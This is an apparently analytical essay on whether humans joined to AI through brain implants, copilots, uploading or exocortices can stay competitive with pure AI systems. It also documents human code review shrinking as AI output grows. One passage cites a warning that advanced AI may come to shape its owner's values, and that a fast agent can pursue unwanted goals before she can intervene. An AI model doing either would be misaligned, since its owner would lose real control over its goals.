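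A harder objection to rule out is that the brain might plan or imagine faster than the body can act. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that all the measurements come from people using a natural body, so they can't rule this out. Jiang doubts that planning and imagining are faster by orders of magnitude, since brains evolved to control bodies that move at a certain speed, but nobody has measured how fast they are.

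A low output rate doesn't mean that little thinking is going on. A grandmaster who spends three minutes choosing among 30 moves produces about 0.03 bits per second, and those few bits may be very valuable. But this example doesn't support the bandwidth argument, because the grandmaster spends the time choosing the move, and a channel 1,000 times wider would not make that any faster.

Suppose the optimists are partly right, and a link lets someone exchange useful information at 50 bits per second instead of 10. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav argues that a faster connection improves a person's position only by a constant factor. If it makes her twice as effective, a machine cancels the gain by becoming twice as capable. If machines in general improved as fast as models did in *TasteVal*, doubling every three months, a fivefold gain would offset about seven months of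 progress.

### What implants can do now

Brain implants are only now becoming as fast as typing by hand. Zheng and Meister cite a 2021 implant that turned imagined handwriting into text at 90 characters a minute, and a 2023 implant that turned attempted speech into text at 62 words a minute. Neuralink's users have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a compilation of the company's announcements.

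Cursor control is faster. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that several Neuralink users have reached 8 to 10 bits per second, the range the company gives for an able-bodied person using a mouse. One user, Nick, exceeded 10 within his first week. Devices outside the skull can be far slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports less than half a bit per second for one such device.

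| Method | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Brainfingers, cursor | 0.3–0.5 |
| Handwriting implant, 2021 | 1.5 |
| Neuralink, typing | 3.3 |
| Speech implant, 2023 | 5.2 |
| Neuralink, best cursor result | Over 10 |
| Mouse, in the Brainfingers study | 4.8–6.4 |
| Mouse, according to Neuralink | 8–10 |

The rates for text assume one bit per character, as the typist's rate does. Cursor rates depend on the size and number of the targets, which is probably why the two figures for a mouse differ. So the table doesn't show whether Nick is slightly faster than someone with a mouse, but he is clearly in the same range. That is an enormous improvement for a paralysed person, but brain surgery would give an able-bodied programmer roughly the speed she already has.

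Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits per second for the company's Connexus implant, on a benchmark that Paradromics designed. That figure is the device's capacity, and the implant will still carry only what its user produces.

More electrodes can still make an implant more accurate and reliable, even if its user never sends more than 10 bits per second. Angle compares an implant to a police speed camera, which needs a sharp picture of a car to read a number plate that takes only a few bytes to send. Likewise, an implant has to pick out the signal for a single intended word from the noisy activity of many neurons.

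By late 2026 the companies were still a long way from merging anyone with AI. Neuralink last reported its number of participants in January, when it had 21. It had trials in four countries, but no health regulator had approved its device. Some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain had pulled back after his operation. The company says 18 of the next 20 participants had better signals after it made corrections. Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk* reports that Musk had announced high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery for 2026. UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ* reports that Neuralink hopes to start implanting healthy people by 2030.

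UNIAN reports that Altman has said he would like to think a question and have ChatGPT answer, but would not have anything implanted in his head. So Merge Labs wants to avoid implants in brain tissue. It raised $252 million in January 2026 to develop a link based on molecules and ultrasound, on a schedule it describes as "in decades rather than years". Another rival, Synchron, places its device in a blood vessel.

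Other companies are working on ultrasound. Constantin's *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (2026) reports that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million in October to read the brain without surgery. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) argues that 1,000 electrodes reach at most 0.001% of the brain, which is enough to move a cursor but not to follow a thought. In June, Aleph published a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living brain, taken through the skull. This kind of ultrasound could cover much more of the brain than electrodes do. But it tracks blood flow, which takes a second or more to respond when neurons fire, so fast changes will be hard to follow.

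### The copilot

Another way to improve a brain–computer interface is to give AI more of the control. Kao and co-authors tested this in *Brain–Computer Interface Control With Artificial Intelligence Copilots* (2025), using electrodes on the scalp. One program translated brain signals into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. A second program, the copilot, inferred what the user was trying to reach and helped steer towards it.

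The copilot let a participant with paralysis hit targets with the cursor at 3.9 times the usual rate. The participant could also use the arm to move blocks to chosen places, which had been impossible without help.

Nearly all of this improvement came from the copilot, since the participant's brain and the electrodes stayed the same. In the time it took to hit 39 targets with the copilot's help, the participant would have hit about ten alone. But the copilot could not have done the task alone either, because without the participant's input it could only have guessed which target was wanted, and if there are eight targets, a guess is right one time in eight. The participant supplied the three bits needed to pick a target, and the copilot did much of the steering.

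Performance rose because the copilot reduced the amount of information the task needed from the brain. Musk plans instead to get more information out of the brain. The copilot's success suggests that a high-bandwidth link helps less as the machine improves, because a capable assistant needs only the goal. For patients who can talk, Zheng and Meister suggest skipping the implant and giving a robot a short spoken command, such as "sip beer".

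Angle objects that this turns people into passengers in their own actions. Many paralysed people want to move an arm themselves, and he thinks nobody who can move would permanently give an AI control of their body. This is a strong argument for better implants, but it is about what people enjoy and value, and a competitor that only wants the blocks moved can give the robot a written list.

### Eyes and screens

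A link could also carry information into the brain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that people don't need a cable in the head to use the internet. Their eyes already take in data very quickly, and the brain has a large visual system to interpret it. Sending in more data would help little unless the rest of the brain could process it faster.

Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cells used for colour vision in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second and the optic nerve up to about 100 million, while a reader uses fewer than 50. If a student turns every page of an anatomy textbook in ten minutes, her eyes receive most of the words, but she learns almost nothing. She needs months to connect the facts with each other and with what she already knows.

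Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call these connections the hard part. On the book's website, *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* argues that an interface could load knowledge faster than reading only if it fit that knowledge to a person's existing thoughts, beliefs and skills. Scientists don't yet know the brain's "data format" for any of these.

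Skills are even harder to transfer. Jiang gives the example of a pianist, whose skill is adapted to the size of her hands, her muscle strength and the way she corrects mistakes. Copying her brain activity into someone with different hands would not make them a pianist. But stimulation might speed up practice, and Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write facts directly.

The modular minds post is more optimistic because it expects brains and neural networks to use similar patterns. There is some support for this. As Aleph describes, researchers have used brain scans to reconstruct pictures that people were looking at. But this only involves reading what someone sees at the moment. To write a year of medical school into a brain, a device would presumably have to change a vast number of connections between neurons without damaging what they already store.

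Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a direct link to the brain may one day let hybrids keep up with purely artificial minds. They compare this to building a cyborg horse that can keep up with a racing car, which nobody could have done before there were racing cars. The analogy depends on the link being much harder to build than a purely artificial mind. The evidence so far supports this, since AI already outperforms people at many tasks and Merge Labs is planning on a timescale of decades. Yudkowsky and Soares add that scientists who began to decode the brain's formats might help AI researchers before they helped patients.

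### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The best argument for a direct link may be that it could transmit knowledge a person can't type. A radiologist may feel uneasy about a scan before she can explain why. If an interface could detect her unease, a program could use it as evidence. Jiang lists error signals, attention and fatigue among the things better recording could pick up, so a program might also learn to detect when she is guessing and ignore her if she overrides its reading then.

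Jiang warns that a brain signal doesn't by itself show what a person means to say. Several words may be active before a person settles on one, and a speech implant shouldn't say all of them. The user has to select and confirm the words, which limits how fast the implant can work. But a program that uses brain signals only as evidence about a scan doesn't need the doctor to confirm anything. It could learn from past cases how much weight to give the doctor's unease, much as the formula of Zöller and colleagues weighted doctors' diagnoses.

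This could produce synergy, and she wouldn't have to judge the machine's advice. The synergy would last only as long as her reaction contains something that the machine can't find in the same scan. Her brain would also be more like a sensor than a partner, because she would supply a signal and the program would decide what it meant.

### A ceiling on speed

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and a human brain has to do five hours of the work. Machines do the other 95 hours of work 1,000 times faster, in 0.095 hours. The job now takes 5.095 hours, so it is about 19.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast machines would leave the five hours of human work, so the job can never be more than 20 times faster.

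In general, if a share s of the work must pass through the brain and the rest runs k times faster, the job takes s + (1 − s)/k of its original time. So

total speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers with many processors in 1967. It gives these speed-ups:

| Share through the brain | Machines 10 times faster | Machines 1,000 times faster | No limit on machines |
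|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |
| None | 10 | 1,000 | Unlimited |

When machines are ten times faster than people, a hybrid with a 5% human share reaches 69% of the speed of a pure machine system. Better judgement could easily make up for that. When machines are 1,000 times faster, the pure machine system finishes about 51 jobs for each one the hybrid finishes. The person works at the same speed as before, but the machines could do much more in the time they spend waiting for her.

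In the *GDPval* estimates, reviewing the machine's attempt took an expert 27% as long as doing the task, which limits the speed-up to 3.7. Lijo's figure of 3.6 is slightly lower because it includes the model's running time.

A direct link would remove only the part of the human share spent passing information between the reviewer and the machine. If the reviewer spends a fifth of the review typing, clicking and scrolling, a perfect link would cut the human share from 27% to about 22% and raise the speed-up from 3.6 to 4.4. For a much larger speed-up, the reviewer would have to review less or think faster, and thinking faster would require changing the brain itself.

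Reviewing less is the easier option. People can lower s by, for example, checking only the riskiest tenth of the work, or setting the goal and leaving the rest to the machine. Each reduction raises the ceiling by giving the person less to do. niplav expects people to become the bottleneck once AI is better than they are at most of a job, partly because machines may have to translate unfamiliar concepts into human ones. A 2017 reply to Musk in The Conversation predicted that people might be useful in such systems at first, but that there would be less reason to include them as the technology improved.

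Under this law, the hybrid is at less of a disadvantage when something else takes longer than the human thinking. Suppose developing a vaccine takes 100 days, of which 60 are a trial that nobody can speed up, five are human thinking and 35 are work that machines do 1,000 times faster. The hybrid needs about 65 days, only 8% longer than the roughly 60 days needed by a pure machine system that also does the thinking 1,000 times faster. One good idea about the vaccine could be worth far more than those five days.

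Working in parallel helps less. If the person thinks while the machine works, the 100-hour job takes five hours instead of 5.095. The job can finish much sooner only if the machine goes ahead without waiting for her.

### Low energy use

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single high-end AI chip can use 700. If energy is scarce in the long run, the brain may be worth keeping as an efficient processor.

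At today's prices this advantage is worth very little. With electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, running a brain for a day would cost about five cents, and running a 1,000-watt machine would cost $2.40. Electricity savings alone would justify paying a person $200 a day only if the machine that replaced them drew more than about 83,000 watts around the clock.

A brain also needs a body, which uses about 100 watts, and the body needs food, housing and transport. The average American accounts for roughly 9,000 watts, including heating, travel and industry. *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* counts energy as one of people's disadvantages in competing with AI.

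Connecting the brain to a machine doesn't solve this problem. A hybrid uses the energy of both parts, so it saves energy only if the brain does work that the machine would need more energy to do. That may be true today for some kinds of work in places with little power. But engineers can keep making chips more efficient, whereas the brain will still use 20 watts.

### Learning from few examples

People's ability to learn from little data is a more valuable advantage. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed 10 bits per second for 100 years without sleeping would take in about 30 billion bits, or less than four gigabytes. The human genome would add less than one gigabyte. Meta trained its Llama 3 language model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is roughly 60 trillion characters. At one bit per character, it is about 2,000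 times the person's lifetime intake.

But a machine has to learn only once, while every new doctor has to go to medical school. If a company copies a trained model a million times, the training data comes to about 60 million bits per copy. So where data is plentiful, people's ability to learn efficiently doesn't help them much.

The ability to learn from few examples helps more where examples are scarce for everyone, as with a new disease, a fault that has happened only twice or the ring attack on KataGo. Even this advantage may not last, because an AI can also learn more from less by choosing informative experiments, as Claude Opus 5.5 did very well in *TasteVal*.

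People can share most of what they learn this way without an implant. A Go player who notices the danger can tell the program's developers to watch for large rings, and at ten bits per second she can type the warning in a few seconds.

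## Whether a hybrid can keep pace only by replacing its biological part

Even a perfect link would leave the brain as slow as it is now, while the machine at the other end kept improving. Several writers have concluded that a hybrid can't stay competitive and also stay a hybrid. Their argument has four steps:

1. The machine part improves quickly, and the biological part improves slowly or not at all.
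2. So the biological part eventually becomes either a negligible share of the whole or a drag on it.
3. A hybrid with a negligible biological part is in practice a pure machine system, and a hybrid with a biological part that slows it down loses to rivals without one.
4. If the person replaces the biological part to avoid this, the result is a machine.

The roboticist Hans Moravec writes in *The Senses Have No Future* that people can either adopt the mechanisms of robots, and so become robots, or "retire into obscurity".

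### The shrinking share

Suppose a brain and the machine joined to it start out contributing equally. The brain never improves, and the machine part doubles every year. After t years, the biological share of the total is

1 / (1 + 2^t).

| Years | Biological share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% |
| 40 | About a trillionth |

Hugo de Garis (2001), who built artificial brains, also arrived at a trillionth in *The Artilect War*, but through a different argument. He claimed that a grain of sugar could in principle hold trillions of times more computing capacity than a human brain. If a mother added such a grain to her baby's brain, he reasoned, the child would spend only about a trillionth of its mental capacity on human thoughts. He called the result an "artilect in human disguise", where "artilect" is his word for a machine of godlike intelligence.

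A later conference paper by de Garis, also called *The Artilect War*, gives the arithmetic behind such numbers. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, and each connection carries at most about ten signals a second, for a total of 10¹⁶. A handheld device that stored one bit on every atom could process 10⁴⁰ bits a second, or 10²⁴ times as many. He expected this kind of storage by about 2020, but ordinary memory chips still don't come close. Raw capacity is also a poor measure of useful thought. Still, the argument holds with a much smaller factor, since ten doublings are enough to make the brain's share tiny.

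People who favour merging with machines have accepted the same arithmetic. In 2001 the physicist Stephen Hawking proposed that people keep up with AI through genetic engineering and direct connections between brains and computers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, known for his forecasts about AI, welcomed the connections in *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001). He wanted to make them with nanobots, tiny robots that would communicate wirelessly with neurons all over the brain. But he thought even this would keep pace with AI only "for a couple of additional decades", until around the middle of the century. He credited Moravec with the point that a hybrid brain would end up "99.999…% nonbiological". If the nonbiological part doubled every year, it would reach that share in about 17 years.

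In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil still expects humans to merge with machines, and he predicts that this will multiply human intelligence a millionfold by 2045. If so, the original brain will contribute about a millionth of the total. Kurzweil regards the rest as an extension of the person, while de Garis thinks the mother in his example has in effect killed her baby. They disagree about whether the result is still the same person, but neither expects the biological part to do much of the thinking.

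The calculation assumes that the contributions of brain and machine can be added together. A small share of the capacity can still matter a lot, as it did when the AI copilot's user chose the target. If brain and machine are complements, the hybrid needs the brain however small its share becomes, but the brain also limits what the hybrid can do. The hybrid can then keep pace with purely artificial minds only if no machine can do the brain's job.

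A hybrid can keep a negligible biological part with little loss of performance. If it is 99.9% machine and the brain doesn't slow the rest down, it will do about as well as its rivals. The person could live comfortably inside a very successful system, but she would contribute so little that its output would drop by only 0.1% if she fell asleep.

### Improving the brain

The argument's first step may be too pessimistic, because people can improve brains too. But even if the biological part doubled every ten years, which would be extraordinary by past standards, its share would fall to 0.1% after about 11 years instead of ten. It would have to improve as fast as the machine to hold its share.

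Kurzweil called it unrealistic to keep up through genetic engineering. An engineered child needs about 20 years to grow up, and in that time a machine whose capability doubles every year becomes a million times more capable. Gene therapy for adults would avoid the wait, but he argued that a brain built from DNA would still be extremely slow compared with electronic circuits, which were already 100 million times faster than the connections between neurons. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) called a genetically engineered superhuman "just a second-rate kind of robot", because its designers could use only the proteins that DNA can specify.

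People could also join their brains to each other. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) gives the example of an economist and a physicist. An idea in physics might solve a problem in economics, but neither knows enough about the other's field to notice. If their brains exchanged signals as the two halves of one brain do, they might see the connection at once. This could be very valuable, but as a way of adding capacity, joining two brains makes up for only one year of doubling. Joining all eight billion people on Earth would make up for about 33 years.

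### The cyborg horse

The cyborg horse that Yudkowsky and Soares describe on the website of *If Anyone Builds It* could in principle keep up with a racing car, but cars would have been on the road for a long time before the horse was ready. Nobody could have built a horse to compete with the Model T using the technology of 1908, when Ford introduced the car, and a head start of two to twenty years wouldn't have helped.

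The analogy relies on the assumption that building a fast machine is easier than improving a body, because every part added to a horse has to work with the animal, while a car designer can ignore muscles. Similarly, the designers of a knowledge implant would have to find out how the brain stores a belief, which AI developers didn't have to do.

The argument also depends on nobody holding back AI development. If governments stopped it for 50 years, researchers would have time to improve the hybrid's biological part. Yudkowsky and Soares want such a halt, and they also want people to enhance human intelligence. They don't expect enhanced people ever to match a superintelligence, but they hope smarter people could find a way out of the danger.

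The delay could also be shorter than it would be with human researchers alone. Machines that surpass people at science could work on brain implants and might finish in a few years what would have taken neuroscientists a century. Hybrids would still arrive later than purely artificial minds, but they could use the best technology available by then.

Even in a hybrid that kept pace, the biological part would still contribute a shrinking share of the performance. Similarly, a cyborg horse that keeps up with a racing car presumably gets nearly all its speed from a motor, and its legs may do nothing.

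### Replacing the brain piece by piece

Since an unchanged brain falls behind, some people would rather replace it. Moravec imagined a robot surgeon doing this while the patient is conscious. The surgeon rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on her brain, measures the top few millimetres of tissue, and writes a program that behaves the same way. The patient can press a button to let the program temporarily take over from the tissue. If she notices no difference, the surgeon connects the program permanently, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. When the skull is empty, the surgeon connects the program to a new body.

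During the operation, the program must run slowly to keep pace with the remaining tissue. Afterwards, the patient can turn up a control labelled "speed" and think 1,000 times faster. Neurons switch fewer than 1,000 times a second, but computer components were already switching billions of times a second when Moravec wrote. At the new speed, an hour's conversation with an ordinary person would seem to last almost six weeks.

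Replacing most of a brain isn't enough, because the speed control can't speed up the biological tissue that remains. Even when 99% of the tissue is gone, every thought that passes through the last 1% has to wait for it. A job with a human step is limited in the same way. Some of the replaced parts could run ahead on work of their own, but the patient can speed up her thinking as a whole only once the last biological piece is gone, and by then she is an emulation rather than a hybrid.

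An emulation avoids other limits of a biological brain. It can copy itself, so a hospital that needs 1,000 surgeons has to train only one. It can also move to a better computer when one becomes available.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from a paper first published in 2010, agrees that people who want to match machines in speed and capacity will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely". He also asks what would happen to a patient's consciousness if a surgeon replaced her brain part by part. It might vanish suddenly when the surgeon replaced one particular neuron, which seems very unlikely. It might fade gradually, but then she would keep insisting that nothing had changed while losing most of her experience. Chalmers finds it most plausible that her consciousness would stay, provided each new part did exactly what the old one had done.

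Chalmers is less sure that the emulation would be the same person. If a scanner copied a man called Dave without harming him, most people would say that the original man was still Dave and the program was somebody else. It is hard to see why destroying the original brain would turn the program into Dave. Chalmers leans towards thinking that a person could survive this, but he would hesitate to try it. The question doesn't affect how well the emulation competes, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to stay competitive herself, since she may only be creating a successor.

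### Minds designed for computers

An emulation might still lose to an AI, because its mind evolved to control a body. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) imagined emulations and AI systems earning their living in the same computer network, where they pay for memory and computing time. He compared an emulation there to a person in a deep-diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. People deprived of their senses soon begin to hallucinate, so an emulation would have to pay for a simulated body and surroundings, which a chess program doesn't need.

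He estimated that a brain could fit into 10¹⁵ bits and that the simulated body and surroundings might take 1,000 times as much. If so, a human emulation would pay about 1,000 times as much rent as an equally clever AI that needed only 10¹⁵ bits. The extra rent could be much smaller, because a simulation can leave out details that nobody looks at and many emulations could share one simulated town.

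Copying a brain may also be an inefficient way to do what it does. In 1989 Moravec compared the retina with programs that detect edges and motion, and estimated from this that a computer running 10¹³ instructions a second could do the work of a whole brain. De Garis put the number of signals between neurons at 10¹⁶ a second. The units differ and both numbers are rough, but an emulation that had to reproduce every signal might need about 1,000 times as much computing as a program that reached the same results by other methods.

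An emulation could save money by simulating only the bodily details it notices. Moravec thought it would then be tempted to replace some of its own ways of thinking with better programs bought from AIs. It would gradually become much like the AIs, and he didn't consider the final result human in any sense. A few emulations might avoid this by selling "human-flavored art".

Replacing the brain solves the problem of speed, but the resulting mind, which evolved in a body, would have to compete with artificial minds that never needed one. It would probably also start later than they do. Sotala and Valpola cite a 2008 roadmap that put emulations around the middle of this century, and AI development is continuing in the meantime.

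### An extension built like the brain

Sotala and Valpola propose a gentler route using an exocortex, an artificial extension that would work with the brain as closely as the brain's own parts work with each other. A person would gradually store memories and do some of her thinking in it. As her brain aged and died, the exocortex would take over, until she existed only there.

The proposal depends on three assumptions:

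- Most of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs variations of one basic algorithm.
- Scientists understand this algorithm well enough to build a compatible device.
- Areas of the cortex can pass what they know to each other, so a person's memories and skills could move into the device.

There is good evidence that the cortex is flexible. When surgeons connected signals from the eyes of young animals to the area that normally handles hearing, that area began to represent images. Adults who receive camera pictures as a pattern of touch on the tongue come to experience them as a kind of sight. But an adult who loses the area for colour vision doesn't get colour back, so the adult cortex's flexibility has limits.

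Sotala and Valpola think that joining minds would also take at least millions of connections. The two halves of the brain communicate through 200 to 250 million fibres. An implant with 1,000 electrodes would need 1,000 times as many to reach one million. Someone would also have to replace the brain regions outside the cortex before a person could live entirely in the device.

An exocortex could make the transition easier to accept. A woman who had used one for 30 years might feel that most of herself was already in it when her brain failed, and she would never have to choose to replace her whole brain at once. But the exocortex wouldn't make the hybrid last. While her brain was alive, the exocortex would have to exchange signals with it at the brain's speed to stay part of one mind. After her brain died, the exocortex could run faster, but it would still use a design copied from the cortex,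 which may be less efficient than one made for computers.

### A small part that sets the goals

Perhaps the biological part doesn't have to do much of the thinking as long as it sets the goals. The brain already works a bit like this. The hypothalamus weighs about four grams, roughly 0.3% of the brain, yet it can make a person look for water. Kurzweil ended his reply to Hawking with a similar hope, that people could shape the future of AI to reflect human values if they could agree on those values.

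But the hypothalamus runs at the same speed as the rest of the brain. Suppose a woman owns an AI agent that works 1,000 times faster than a person. If she gives it a goal on Monday, by Friday it has had the equivalent of about 11 years to pursue that goal. She contributes nothing while it works, so the agent is a purely artificial system that she owns.

To stay part of a hybrid, she would have to guide the agent as it works. Suppose a human employee asks her one question a day about what she wants. The agent does 1,000 days of the employee's work in eight hours, so at the same rate it would ask her 1,000 questions. If she takes a minute to answer each one and the agent waits, the work takes almost 25 hours, and a rival agent that asks no questions finishes about three times as much in that time.

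She could answer only the ten most important questions, which would slow the agent by just 2%. This strongly supports the reply, because it shows that even a very slow person can set goals without delaying the agent much. But the agent has to decide which ten questions to send her and settle the other 990 by predicting what she would say. The better it predicts her, the less often her ten answers change anything. If it predicts her badly, it may do several months' work that she never wanted in an afternoon.

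The owner may also be too slow to prevent harm. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when rapid automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse of the stock market. An owner can set limits in advance, such as a rule that stops trading when prices fall too far, but she has to anticipate which limits she will need.

Sotala and Yampolskiy also warn that advanced AI may become better at changing people's values than people are at changing the AI's. An owner would then still set her AI's goals, but the AI would have influenced which goals she chose. A direct link to her brain wouldn't prevent this and might make it easier. Whether a small biological part really controls a large artificial one therefore depends mostly on whether the builders gave the artificial part the goal of following her.

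If they succeed, she can get what she wants from a system that competes very well without being part of its mind, just as a shareholder can benefit from a company without being on its engineering team. That may be enough for most people who hope to keep up with machines.

### Minds that hand over their functions

A mind can also lose its human part gradually, by buying replacements for its abilities one at a time. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagined a world of emulations that can buy mental abilities from each other. One emulation stops doing arithmetic because a specialised module does it better. Then it hires a module to put its thoughts into words, and finally one that examines its goals and makes its personal decisions. Each purchase makes it more efficient. Bostrom expected emulations that kept doing these things themselves to lose out over time, and compared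 them to people who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans.

People can't completely replace their biological part today, because nobody can buy a replacement for the part of the brain that makes decisions. *Technology will destroy human nature*, an essay by Sotala, treats this inability as one of the limits that protect people now but that technology could remove.

Bostrom saw no good reason to assume that the most efficient minds will be structured roughly like human ones. That structure may be best only for brains made of neurons, which can't copy their parts or exchange them with other brains. He did consider the possibility that a mathematics module might work well only with a language module tailored to it, and that both might need a matching module for decisions, in which case minds couldn't be split into separate modules.

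Bostrom didn't think it mattered much whether a mind ran on neurons or silicon, but he worried that the functions people value might disappear along the way. If none of the modules were conscious, a rich and technically brilliant society would contain nobody who could enjoy it. Even if its members were conscious, the most successful might be those that worked all the time and had given up music, friendship and jokes. He offered both scenarios as possibilities and predicted neither.

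He distinguished two ways such minds could lose. They could exhaust their resources and die out, or survive while controlling an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and doubles its wealth every year. The other spends a tenth of its income on things it enjoys, so it grows 90% as fast. After ten years, the second group owns a third of the total. After 100 years, it owns about 0.1%, although it is vastly richer than at the start.

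In that case, the second group would lose the competition but live comfortably as long as it kept its property. Bostrom doubted that it could protect that property from the first group indefinitely.

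## How competition removes people while hybrids still lead, and what could keep them

A hybrid can lose its human part long before the human brain becomes too slow to be useful. Employers care about cost, speed and convenience as well as quality, so they may drop a person who still improves the work. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that a machine can replace a worker if it does her job "almost as well as" she does and costs less than her salary.

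### Copies that never stop working

Suppose an expert and her AI together finish ten good reports an hour, while the AI alone finishes six. In a 40-hour week, the hybrid finishes 400 reports. The AI alone can run all 168 hours and finish 1,008. Horrocks's slow power loom beat the hand weaver partly because it could run for more hours.

The ease of copying AI systems widens the gap, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Suppose a company has 100 hybrids and trains enough new ones to increase that number by 20% each year. A rival starts with one AI system and makes copies, doubling the number every six months. Within four years, the rival has more AI systems than the company has hybrids. An investor who wants fast growth may therefore back the rival even if each AI system does worse work than a hybrid.

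Employment law can give employers a further reason to replace people with machines. If payroll taxes and other duties add 25% to a $60,000 salary, the worker costs her employer $75,000. A $70,000 machine is then cheaper for the employer, even though it costs more than the worker earns.

These advantages matter less when there is no extra work to do. A clinic that takes 400 scans a week doesn't need the capacity to read 1,008, and may prefer to pay for a more accurate hybrid.

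### Waiting for approval

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set engineers a target of using AI to double the number of code changes they completed, within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

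| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The company doubled its output in ten months, partly for reasons other than AI. The study's main estimate is that using AI multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5.

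Because the company also had more active developers, the total number of proposed changes grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. For every 100 changes before the target, there were about 310 afterwards, and the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The number that got a written comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, so people were doing more careful reviewing than before, but the number of changes grew faster.

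Changes written by AI also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same developer. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so rework doesn't seem to explain the delay. The company kept up mainly by having changes bypass human reviewers, and towards the end of the study it began letting software approve some.

### Whether the company needed less review

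The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. This may suggest that much of the human review had been a waste of time.

But most changes got an automated review, so the result is little evidence about code that neither a person nor a machine checked. Reversals are also a poor measure of damage, because somebody has to notice a fault and trace it to a particular change before reversing it, which becomes less likely when fewer people read the code. A program can also get harder to maintain without any single change being worth reversing. He and colleagues looked for follow-up repairs too, but only in the first two weeks after a change. They conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but say they can't rule out slower harm.

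Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error would do, as in Lijo's model. A button in the wrong colour may take a few minutes to fix, while a flaw that exposes customers' data may cost millions, yet each could count as one reversal. The finding therefore gives some support for skipping human review when a change is easy to undo and software can test it, but much less for skipping review of a payment system. A better test would skip human review for a random selection of changes and track their faults for a year or more.

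The company didn't wait for such a test. Its target was based on the number of completed changes, and bypassing human reviewers helped raise that number, whatever the effect on the code. So competition can end a hybrid period before anyone knows whether the people have stopped helping.

Publicly available AI software shows a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few busy contributors may have caused it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, to below 30%. Even the earlier rate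 was lower than that of other contributors.

Teams may also automate code review because they have too many changes to read, as interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest. In its survey, 79% of developers used AI to understand changes or guide their own review, but at most 23% let it write review comments autonomously. Most of these reviewers were still part of a hybrid, with the machine doing some of the reading.

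### Corrections that train the replacement

A person who corrects a machine produces an example of what the machine should have done. The software company's AI tools recorded which suggestions its developers accepted. He and colleagues used these records for research, but the makers of such tools can use them to train their models. In September 2025 the maker of Cursor, a code editor the software company had used, reported that it had trained its autocomplete model on users' decisions to accept or reject suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

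Suppose a reviewer corrects two of the machine's answers each working day. She makes about 500 corrections a year, and 1,000 such reviewers make half a million. A model trained on these corrections may stop making many of those mistakes, including the ones that justified hiring the reviewers. A reviewer can't protect her job by withholding corrections, since her employer pays her to make them.

The records leave out some of what she knows. They may show that a doctor changed a diagnosis, but not that she did so because the patient was limping. They can also mislead. At the software company, people approved about half of the changes without comment, and a model trained on those approvals couldn't distinguish reviewers who had read the code from those who hadn't.

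### Skills that fade

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a problem with automating most of a job and leaving a person to watch the machine. The person has to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the job is hardest, but has had little practice because the machine normally does the work. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training. Bainbridge also thought the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had once run the process by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have the same skills.

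Recent studies have found signs of this with AI. Budzyń and co-authors (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the drop. In a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), 52 programmers worked with an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI help averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, and those without it averaged 67%.

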